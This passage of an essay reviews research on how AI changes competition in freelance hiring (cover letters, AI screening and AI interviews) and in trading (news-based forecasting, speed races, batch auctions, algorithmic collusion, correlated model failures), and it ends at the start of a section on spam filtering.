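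If the costs are 0.1 for able applicants and 0.3 for weaker ones, the employer can ask for something ten times as demanding. The costs are then 1 and 3 again, and only the able applicants do it. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where workers can buy AI output to help produce the work that employers judge them by. Abler workers still set themselves apart, but AI makes the best of them work harder. Asking for more does not help if AI has made the cost the same for everyone, because any task is then as easy for weaker applicants as for able ones.

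### What happened on Freelancer.com

The best evidence on which of these has happened comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short digital jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and the 2.7 million applications they attracted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own tool that drafts a proposal with one click.

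To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood the task. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal got no credit for it if the worker had sent almost the same text to another employer. The platform's click records also showed how long workers spent between opening a job post and applying.

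Before ChatGPT, the results were consistent with Spence's theory. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when spending more time on it. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, compared with under $7 for general quality alone. Workers with tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, largely because they had made more of an effort.

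The effort took only about a minute and a half on average. The average job had 29 applicants and paid the winner about $113, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers filled only about 40% of the jobs, so an average application was worth less than two dollars. With so little to gain, a minute and a half of work is enough to deter someone who is unlikely to win, but AI can easily replace that work.

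Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer scored lower. By 2024, a proposal one standard deviation better was worth only $15 to employers, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer reflected effort. The time workers spent still predicted success, but employers cannot see it.

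To estimate whether employers ended up with worse workers, which these comparisons do not show, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model. They assumed that people make the best choices open to them and inferred from those choices what people know and want. In the model, each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the application, and each employer chooses the applicant who looks like the best value. Effort is easier for abler workers. From the prices and efforts recorded before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job, and then how much employers would pay for ability. Finally, they removed the written signal from the model and recalculated everyone's choices, with employers relying on price and on visible facts such as reputation and country.

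In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they win fewer jobs when price matters more. Hiring fell by 24% for the most able, most expensive workers and rose by 39% for the least able, most expensive workers. The average winning price fell by 5%. Workers' total gain from the market fell by 4%, while employers gained slightly because lower prices more than made up for weaker hires.

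The 19% probably overstates what has happened so far, because the simulation removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2024 still paid something for tailored proposals. The model also leaves out the private chats in which employers can question applicants before choosing. Because Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from effort, they would count a gifted programmer who puts no effort into proposals as a weak one.

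### The letter-writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) looked more closely at Freelancer.com's own tool. The platform offered it only to workers on its more expensive membership plans, so the researchers could compare workers with and without it. Their data cover 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

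Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who used to write generic letters improved most. For workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average, access to the tool produced about half the average gain. This is closer to the case in which AI makes the effort of tailoring a letter equal for everyone than to the case in which it reduces everyone's effort by the same proportion.

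After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks became 52% weaker, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. A callback here means that the employer starts a private chat with an applicant. Employers who had hired on the platform before reacted more strongly. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger.

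Workers who kept writing their own letters lost too. The link between letters and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so applicants who had written a careful letter themselves could not prove it. This part of the study compares the market before and after the tool's launch, with no unaffected market as a control, so some of the decline may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier.

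Effort may still help applicants. Workers sent over three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of generating them, and the same worker was more likely to win a job after spending longer on the draft. Perhaps employers notice the editing, or perhaps people edit more when a job suits them.

Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many workers completed them, or what they paid. Hiring totals could stay stable even if different workers were hired. When Galdin and Silbert removed the signal completely in a simulation, the number of hires fell by only 1.5%, because the main effect was on who got the work. Prices fell by 5% in the simulation. Cui and colleagues may not have seen a similar fall because they followed the market for only five months after the launch, during which the letters lost about half of their influence on callbacks.

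### How far two studies of one platform count as two

The two studies score text differently, and one models the whole market while the other compares workers with and without a tool. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes from one odd way of measuring tailoring. But they share a platform, an AI tool and part of the same period. About half of Galdin and Silbert's jobs involved the programming language that Cui and colleagues also studied, and Cui and colleagues credit Galdin and Silbert with first measuring the signal this way. The two studies together therefore provide not much more evidence than one would about whether other job markets behave the same way.

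The damage could be smaller on Freelancer.com than elsewhere. Employers there can easily see reviews of past work, so they had something besides applications to rely on, and the platform caps how many applications a worker can send each month. Cui and colleagues expect worse results for first-time job seekers and for college admissions, where there are fewer other ways to judge ability.

Experiments outside the platform also find a loss, but a modest one. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) found that employers and investors became 4–9% less accurate at picking the better job applicants and startup founders when those applicants and founders could use ChatGPT. However, accuracy rose when they judged applicants and founders from non-English-speaking countries. The paper attributes this to AI helping the experts in this group much more than the others, which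 made the experts easier to spot.

In the letter example, suppose an able engineer who writes poor English would need 2.5 units of effort to write a convincing letter, and a weaker applicant would need 3. Neither writes, because an interview is worth only 2. If AI takes care of the English, the engineer's effort might fall to 0.5, while the weaker applicant, who has no relevant experience to describe, might still need more than 2. Only the engineer would then write, so the letter would separate them. Better English does not always have this effect. Many workers on Freelancer.com live in countries where English is not the main language, yet the signal still weakened on that site.

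Writing help can also make an application clearer. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which software that corrected spelling and grammar in résumés raised hiring without making employers less satisfied. Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI is harmful when applicants all want to look as good as possible for the same job, and helpful when they want to explain which jobs suit them, which may reconcile these findings. More applicants would have a reason to explain their fit in a market with plenty of work.

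### Software that reads applications

Employers use AI too. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than half of American firms, and nearly all of the Fortune 500, use it in recruitment. But if the text of an application no longer reflects ability, software that reads every application closely may only pick up differences unrelated to the job.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had several AI models rewrite them, and then had the models compare the versions. Most models tended to choose their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified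 people who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

When Xu and colleagues had the models compare two AI-written versions, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over that of other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference. If a screening model favours AI text in general, the advantage disappears once all applicants use AI, and until then only people who write for themselves are worse off. If it favours its own text, applicants' chances still depend partly on guessing which model the employer uses, even when everyone uses AI.

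The models in this experiment are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Employers can also reduce the bias. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, cut its preference for its own text over human text by 17–63%. Xu and colleagues warn that without intervention, the style of the dominant models may become entrenched.

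Applicants may also differ in how well they can embellish an application with AI, a skill that adds nothing to how well they do the job. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models employers facing growing differences in this skill. In the extreme case, employers who keep trusting polished applications would select people for their skill at embellishment.

### Interviews by AI

Employers can use AI to gather new evidence about applicants, for example by interviewing all of them, instead of reading their applications more closely. Interviews reveal more than cover letters, but employers usually interview only a few people because recruiters' time is expensive.

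The largest experiment took place at a recruitment firm in the Philippines that hires entry-level customer service staff for large companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. All applicants then took a standard test of language and analytical skills, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

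Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants whom the AI interviewed and to 8.70% of those whom a human interviewed. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. The new hires did not drop out early at a higher rate, as they should have if the AI had only made weak candidates look good. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, and attributes the gain mainly to consistency, because the AI covered the same topics with everyone while recruiters each interviewed in their own way.

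About 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of interviews. When the AI had done the interviewing, recruiters relied less on interview scores and more on the language test. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm after the experiment ended.

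In this firm, anyone good enough got an offer, so better interviews could lead to more hires. When many people compete for one job, a better interview can only change who gets it. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of choice with junior technical jobs at micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the paper's four authors. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed a 30–40 minute AI interview. Some recruiters saw only résumés and an automatic résumé score, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiter had picked whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates.

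The manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The difference was barely statistically significant. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants, found a similar gap of 20 percentage points that was not quite significant.

The report helped partly by exposing false claims. About a fifth of the people who completed the second experiment's interview listed a required skill, such as the programming language JavaScript, in which the AI found no ability. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments on whether candidates had a skill. AI-written résumés may make the problem worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes experiments in which guardrails in the prompts and human checks each reduced unsupported claims in résumés, but neither caught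 every subtle error.

Completing the interview also signals effort, because it takes about twenty times as long as writing a proposal on Freelancer.com used to. Three quarters of the people Aka and colleagues invited did not complete it. Five months later, 16% of the people who dropped out of the second experiment's interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who took it and failed. People who finished seem to have been looking for a job more seriously, whether or not they were good at the work.

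In the letter example, the signal worked because it took able applicants less effort. A long interview may be a greater burden for them, since they are more likely to have a job already or to have other offers. Avery and colleagues found signs of this among more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. When the next step was a one-way interview, in which applicants record their answers for a person or software to review later, the share who continued was 53% lower than in a group with no interview. When the interview was live, online and with a person, the share was only 20% lower. The one-way format put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women more than men. In a follow-up survey experiment, people said they expected more competition in one-way interviews and thought them less fair.

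Among applicants who completed the interview, AI scores predicted success a year later at least twice as well as recruiters' scores did. The method can therefore judge participants well while driving away some of the applicants the employer most wanted.

Letting applicants choose their interviewer might keep more of them, and 78% of those who had the choice in the Philippines picked the AI. But people with lower test scores were more likely to pick it, so the firm can learn something about ability from the choice. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes, workers gain and the firm makes worse hires if it ignores the choice. If the firm takes the choice into account, it makes better hires, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if it had assigned interviewers at random.

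### Whether the old match comes back

These experiments suggest that AI interviews can pick out good candidates better than résumés can. None of them compares hiring now with hiring before applicants had AI, so they do not show that employers choose as well as they did then. They also test AI mainly on the employer's side. An applicant with an earpiece or a second screen could get answers from an AI during the interview, just as applicants now get letters from one. Micro1's system already gives each interview an automated proctoring score, presumably because some candidates try this.

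If they succeed, employers will have to move on again, perhaps to supervised tests or in-person interviews. Each new signal would work only until AI could imitate it. Much of the burden would fall on applicants, since a person who applies for 50 jobs and faces a 40-minute interview for each would spend about 33 hours in interviews. Employers would still have to sort whatever they receive. Hiring would then start to look like an arms race between applicants and employers rather than among applicants.

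On Freelancer.com, employers turned to track records instead, but these do not fully replace the proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible facts about workers, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in the ability that proposals used to reveal. A good reputation predicts a good result, but it is little help in judging which of two workers with similar reviews is better suited to a particular job.

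A shift to track records is hardest on people who have none. By a rough calculation from Cui and colleagues' estimates, a worker whose reputation score was 0.1 lower than a rival's, on a scale from 0 to 1, could initially make up the difference in callbacks with a letter whose similarity to the job post was 0.16 higher. After the tool was introduced, the letter's similarity had to be 0.41 higher. The average similarity before the tool was about 0.11, so few newcomers could close even this small gap by writing well. The calculation rests on correlations and would not hold exactly for any one worker.

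In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the platform rose from 12.5% before ChatGPT to 20.7% afterwards, while the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. More people were trying to get a first job just as employers began to care more about previous jobs. Without reviews, newcomers struggle to win the jobs that would earn them reviews, and a well-written proposal used to be one way to overcome this.

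AI interviews could provide another signal of ability. Aka and colleagues tested how well a statistical model could predict who would pass the final human interview, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the AI interview report raised the score from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates. The gain was smaller for more senior candidates, from 0.78 to 0.86, because their records were already informative. Interviews therefore help employers most in judging people who are shut out for lack of a track record, provided there is time for the interview and nobody is giving the candidate the answers.

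Track records may not stay reliable either. Completed projects and published articles were hard to fake partly because they took a long time to produce. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) describes an earlier model by other researchers in which AI can increase routine research output but make it a weaker sign of talent. *AI and the Market for Signals* adds that early work teaches people skills as well as displaying them, so someone who lets AI do it may look qualified without having learned those skills.

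Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire people for short trials and judge their ability from the work. Short trials are more practical for a $100 coding task than for a permanent job that someone would have to leave another job to try.

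## Trading: which early advantages last

On Freelancer.com, workers who had collected good reviews before AI-written proposals became common kept an advantage over newcomers who had the same writing tool. This advantage resembles lock-in more than a temporary lead, which disappears when rivals catch up.

An early adopter has a lasting advantage if it still wins more often once its rival has the same tools and knows how to use them. Having made more money in the meantime is not enough. Suppose two funds start with $100 million each, and one uses AI to earn 12% a year while the other earns 10%. After three years the second fund gets the same AI, and from then on both earn the same return. The first fund now has $140.5 million and the second has $133.1 million, so the first stays 5.6% richer. But it no longer earns higher returns than its rival, so its advantage was temporary. It would be lock-in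 only if the extra $7.4 million helped the fund earn higher returns.

Whether a trader's advantage lasts depends on where it comes from. A trader can understand news better than others, react to it faster, or own something that rivals cannot get.

### Better forecasts

Suppose a company announces good news that makes its shares worth $101 while the price is still $100. Each fund that works this out buys 1,000 shares. Their buying pushes up the price, and they all pay the resulting price. If the analysis costs each fund $200, funds keep joining until the price reaches $100.80, where a profit of 20 cents a share just covers the cost. If AI cuts the cost to $20, more funds join and the price reaches $100.98.

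The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why the price cannot reach $101 unless the analysis is free. If prices always reflected all available information, traders could not recover the cost of their research, so they would stop doing it and prices would stop reflecting what it finds. Some profit has to remain to pay for the research, and AI reduces the amount needed but does not eliminate it.

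The last fund to join earns as much of the remaining profit as the first. A fund that got AI while the others still paid $200 would make $180 on each announcement, but only until they caught up.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested whether a language model could make such profits. They had GPT-4 and other models judge whether news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The headlines concerned 4,123 American stocks between October 2021 and May 2024. The training data for their version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021, so the model could not have memorized the later price movements.

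GPT-4's judgments of headlines matched the direction of the first price movement on about nine days in ten. That movement was over too quickly for anyone to profit from it by reading the headline. But prices kept drifting the same way for another day or two, especially for small companies and after bad news. Buying shares with good headlines and betting against those with bad ones earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. Only firms with very low trading costs could have kept much of this.

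The paper's October 2025 update reports how the strategy's Sharpe ratio changed over time. This ratio compares a strategy's average return with how much the return varies, so a higher ratio means steadier profits.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | ChatGPT from the end of November |
| 2023 | 2.33 | GPT-4 from March |
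| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | Both |

The decline is what one would expect if more traders were using language models to read the news. Lopez-Lira and Tang call it "suggestive evidence", but even that may be too strong, because more than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, when almost nobody outside AI companies had access to these models. Some funds may already have been using language models of their own, or the market may have changed for unrelated reasons.

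The periods are also short. By a standard approximation, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2 when measured over one quarter and about 1.5 when measured over five months. The fall over the whole period is probably real, but the drop from 2.33 to 1.22 could be chance.

A sharper test would compare headlines that older models can interpret with headlines that only newer ones can. If adoption is the cause, profits should vanish first on the headlines that older models can interpret. The paper has the data to begin this test. In it, GPT-4's biggest advantages over GPT-3.5 were on complicated subjects, such as company insiders trading their own firm's shares.

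In an i3-invest interview, *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said the basic strategy has probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets. The paper's model predicts that wider use of AI will make prices more accurate but leave some predictability, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies.

### Speed

When every fund draws the same conclusion from the same headline, the first to trade makes the profit. Speed is a different kind of advantage from a good forecast, because a fund can profit from being first even when all the others know what the share is worth.

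The profit comes from out-of-date offers. A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and sell, and earns the small gap between the two prices. Suppose it offers to buy a share at $9.99 and to sell it at $10.01. Prices then jump in a related market, and every firm connected to the exchange can tell that the share is now worth $10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at $10.01, while other firms send messages to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If another firm's message arrives first, that firm makes 4 cents a share at the market maker's expense, which traders call "sniping".

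If ten firms are equally fast and one of them is the market maker, it cancels an outdated quote before another firm trades on it only one time in ten. Equal speed gives every firm the same chance, but the profit from trading on an outdated quote is as large as before. Market makers recover their losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for those losses.

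Faster technology for everyone does not change this. A firm that reacts in 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) beats one that reacts in 110, and it still wins if both become ten times faster and react in 10 and 11. In contest theory terms, an exchange that serves messages strictly in order is extremely decisive, because a tiny lead wins the whole prize. A firm that stops investing gets sniped by the others, so each keeps paying for faster equipment. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma.

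*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) used exchange data timed to the millisecond to study a futures contract and a fund that both track the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their prices should move together, so when one moved first, a fast trader could profit from the other. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the opportunities did not become smaller or rarer. This one trade was worth an estimated $75 million or so a year. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed without reducing the profit available, whereas profits from a good forecast shrink as rivals copy it.

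Races are hard to measure across a whole market because ordinary market data leave out the firms that lose them. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British stocks, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

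For a typical stock in the FTSE 100, Britain's main share index, Aquilina and colleagues counted 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the next firm by only 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in these stocks. The average race was worth only about £2, but there were so many that they amounted to a tax of about half a basis point (0.005%) on trading, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. If the pattern held worldwide, races would have been worth about $5 billion a year in shares alone.

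Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They also did about 80% of the trading against stale prices but supplied only 42% of the offers traded against, so money tended to flow to them from everyone else. Nine weeks of data cannot show whether the same firms stayed on top, though the concentration suggests lock-in. An exchange serves whichever message arrives first, so a newcomer with equally good equipment would compete on equal terms. But that equipment includes microwave links between financial centres and space on the rooftops of exchanges, which may be hard for a newcomer to get.

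The data are more than ten years old and provide little evidence about modern AI. A language model that takes a second to read a headline is 100,000 times too slow to win a race by 10 microseconds. AI is more likely to lead to new, slower races, in which funds that all use language models compete to finish reading first.

### Slowing the race down

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all orders that arrive during each interval, treat them as simultaneous and fill them at a single price.

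A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, the market maker has time to cancel its old offer. If it fails to, the other firms have to outbid each other for its shares, and the price rises towards $10.05. Firms therefore compete on price instead of speed. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, based on the size of the races and not on the observed effect of a change in the rules.

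Auctions also delay the effect of new information on prices, because no trades take place between them. Longer intervals make prices staler, while very short ones allow some of the sniping to return. Aldridge's survey, which is fairly critical of batch auctions, cites the Taiwan stock exchange, which switched to continuous trading in 2020 after years of batch auctions. Prices became more accurate and trading easier in the shares of small and medium-sized companies, with little change for the largest. But fast traders took more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the smaller stocks.

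Taiwan had shortened the interval between its auctions from 25 seconds to 5 by 2014, but 5 seconds is still fifty times the interval that Budish and colleagues suggested. The switch therefore shows that continuous trading can beat slow auctions. It is weaker evidence against auctions held ten times a second, which would delay the average order by a twentieth of a second.

In Europe, auctions run alongside continuous markets. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) cites an April 2026 report in which the EU's markets regulator found that ordinary continuous trading declined between 2022 and 2025 while frequent batch auctions and several other ways of trading grew. But traders may not rely on these auctions to find the right price. Aldridge notes that in the regulator's earlier review, 99.9% of the orders in such auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. If all trading moved to auctions,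 there would be no continuous price for these orders to follow.

Established exchanges earn money by selling faster access, which gives them a reason to keep continuous trading. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) attributes this explanation to Budish and others. A speed race can therefore last even when exchanges could adopt a remedy.

### Leads that pay for the next lead

A temporary lead can become lasting if its profits pay for something that makes the next win more likely. Suppose a data set costs $2 million a year and raises a fund's return by one percentage point. Only funds with more than $200 million would profit from buying it. A fund with $300 million would gain $3 million, while one with $100 million would gain only $1 million. If the larger fund's better results then attract more investors, it can afford still more expensive data the next year.

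Better models could have the same effect. Over Lopez-Lira and Tang's full sample, the strategy of trading on news headlines had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with GPT-3.5. If only large funds could afford the best model, they could keep profiting from difficult news after everyone else learned to profit from easy news.

Size has disadvantages too. The headline strategy worked best for small companies, whose shares a large fund cannot buy in quantity without driving up the price. Some of the profits should therefore remain available to small funds, though I know of no data showing whether the disadvantages of size outweigh the advantages.

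*Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* shows how much of a lead can survive when the rival gets a weaker version of the technology. Dynamite is an extra move that beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. In the three-move game, a player who alone has Dynamite wins one more game than it loses in every nine. With seven ordinary moves, when the leader's Dynamite beats three of them, the edge falls to one game in 35.

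If the follower then gets a Dynamite that beats two of the leader's moves, the leader's edge may fall by about a fifth, to one game in 45. But another weaker version, which also beats two moves, puts the follower ahead by one game in 56.

This is because the leader's Dynamite can replace some of its ordinary moves. In the first case, the follower's Dynamite beats a move the leader hardly needs, because the leader's Dynamite defeats the same opposing move. In the second case, the follower's Dynamite beats a move the leader cannot replace. So a trading firm with a weaker model might still catch up if that model was good at the right things, and ranking models by general ability would not be enough to predict which firm would win.

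A lead cannot grow in this game, because winning one round does not help a player win the next. The follower also never gets the same tool as the leader, so even a permanent edge of one game in 45 comes from unequal adoption and isn't lock-in as defined here. It would be lock-in if the leader's winnings kept the follower from getting the better version.

### When equal traders stop competing

One danger is that a single trader stays ahead. Another is that traders with identical algorithms may learn to trade less aggressively together, which raises their profits at the expense of everyone else.

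Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $112 while its price is $100, and every thousand shares they buy pushes the price up by $1. The more each one buys, the more expensive the shares become for both. The formulas in Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, then imply the following:

| | Shares each trader buys | Final price | Profit for each |
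|---|---|---|---|
| The two compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| The two act as a cartel | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |

The cartel makes 12.5% more, and the price ends up further from the shares' true value. Either trader could earn more by secretly buying more than 3,000 shares, so human traders would normally need an agreement to hold back.

Dou and colleagues simulated a market with two such traders, both run by the same simple learning algorithm. It keeps a score for each possible order size, usually chooses the size with the best score and sometimes tries another. The algorithms had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. In a fairly calm market, their profits were about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or roughly 10% more than competitors would have earned. In the example above, that would mean each trader buys 3,500 shares, the price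 ends at $107 and each earns $17,500.

The algorithms continued to hold back because they punished each other for trading more. One algorithm, forced to buy more than usual for a single round, earned more in that round. In the next round both traded aggressively and lost money, and then they held back again. When the algorithms could no longer observe the previous price, neither could tell that the other had stopped holding back, and the extra profit disappeared.

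In markets with a lot of random trading, the algorithms held back because of a learning error. A large order sometimes coincides with a wave of random buying and loses a lot of money. The algorithm then gives large orders a low score and seldom tries them again, so the score stays too low. Scores that are too high after a lucky result do get corrected, because the algorithm keeps repeating what seems to work. Both traders therefore became too cautious, which raised the profits of both. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

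These results come from a simulation presented as a proof of concept. The algorithms needed between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per millisecond, that would take between one day and about eight and a half years of trading, and the market's basic conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

The two traders also used identical algorithms with identical settings. Dou and colleagues think real traders might stay with similarly basic algorithms, because anyone who upgraded would provoke the others to do the same until nobody made much profit. In the usual arms race, by contrast, each side buys the better tool whatever its rival does. Staying with basic algorithms requires every trader to value future cooperation more than an immediate gain, and to trust the others not to upgrade first.

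Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper itself says that the algorithms have no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters for the law, which mostly targets agreements between competitors, but other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. Ordinary competing traders also hold back somewhat. In the example above, they stop at $108 because buying more would raise their own costs. The simulation, however, compares the algorithms with traders who already hold back in this way, and still finds that the algorithms earn higher profits and make prices less accurate.

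One way to break up such an arrangement is to refuse to join it. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a theoretical market in which the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers. AI agents keep the price high, and then one seller takes over its own pricing with a simple method that, over time, does about as well as the best fixed price would have done.

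If that seller's profits were no higher than the median, the market price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N of its maximum, where N is the number of sellers and ln is the natural logarithm. The limit is about 85% of the maximum with two sellers, 33% with ten and 6% with a hundred. A single independent seller therefore lowers the price a lot in a crowded market but may lower it only a little when there are two sellers, as in Dou and colleagues' simulation. If the AI agents can recognize which seller has switched and adapt to it, the price can stay high however many sellers there are.

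Collina and colleagues cite several field studies that link pricing algorithms to higher prices, though in shops and other businesses rather than financial markets. One of them, by Assad and others, found that in places with two or three German petrol stations, margins rose at customers' expense only when all of the stations had adopted the software.

### Errors that everyone makes at once

Traders who all use the same AI can also all make the same mistake. In the earlier example, funds bought a share until its price reached $100.98 because they calculated it was worth $101. If they had all relied on one model that misread the announcement, they would have pushed the price to $100.98 even if the share was worth only $99. If each had made its own judgment, some would have bought and others sold, and many of their mistakes would have cancelled out.

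Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, make the general argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Financial systems can usually absorb one firm's failure because other firms are unaffected, but a fault in a shared model affects all of its users.

Suppose a hundred trading agents each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they all run on one model and fail only when it does, all hundred fail together on 1% of days. An average of one agent fails per day in both cases, so checking each agent separately would not reveal the difference. Adding nine hundred more agents based on the same model would not reduce the 1%.

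The argument is theoretical, and the paper's numbers are illustrative. The argument also covers agents that copy one another, especially under stress, and so can fail together even without a shared model. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the danger, because some of the harm is irreversible by the time anyone detects it. They recommend limiting in advance how much the financial system depends on any single model.

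Real markets had a milder version of this problem in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to Aldridge, high-speed trading firms did not start the crash but made it worse, as offers to buy and sell disappeared. These firms were not using language models, and they didn't need a common model to react badly to the same event.

If funds used a variety of models, they would be less likely to make the same mistake and would probably find it harder to learn to hold back together. But some models would be better than others, so requiring variety would also give some funds an advantage. A regulator could reduce that advantage by capping only the share of trading that any one model handles, which would let each fund choose among the best few.

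## Spam filtering and software security: attack and defence with unequal tasks

Two funds that read the same headline are doing the same job, so the same model helps both in roughly the same way. A spammer and a mail filter do different jobs. The spammer makes money if a tiny fraction of messages reach someone who pays. The filter has to judge every message that arrives, and it does harm each time it blocks one that the recipient wanted. In software security, an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, repair them and get the repairs onto every machine. It is therefore hard to predict which side gains from equal access to AI. So far the evidence is more reassuring for mail than for software.

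### How a filter decides

Mail filters combine several kinds of evidence. They examine a message's content, such as its words, links and attachments, and the reputation of the address, domain and computer that sent it. They use authentication to check whether the message really comes from the domain it names. They also learn from users, who mark messages as spam or move them out of the spam folder. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* describes this feedback as key to the process.

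AI weakens some of this evidence more than the rest. A language model can rewrite a message in a second, but a newly registered domain still has no record of good behaviour.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between a spam filter and a spammer who adapts to it. The filter scores each feature of a message by how much more common that feature is in spam than in genuine mail, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a genuine message is 99 times as bad as receiving a spam one, the filter should block only messages that are more than 99% likely to be spam.

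The spammer in this model looks for the cheapest changes that would get a message under the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. If a disguise costs three cents and delivery is worth two, the spammer sends the message unchanged and the filter catches it. A disguise can also cost the spammer sales by spoiling the pitch. So a filter can succeed without recognizing every disguise, as long as the ones that work cost more than delivery is worth.

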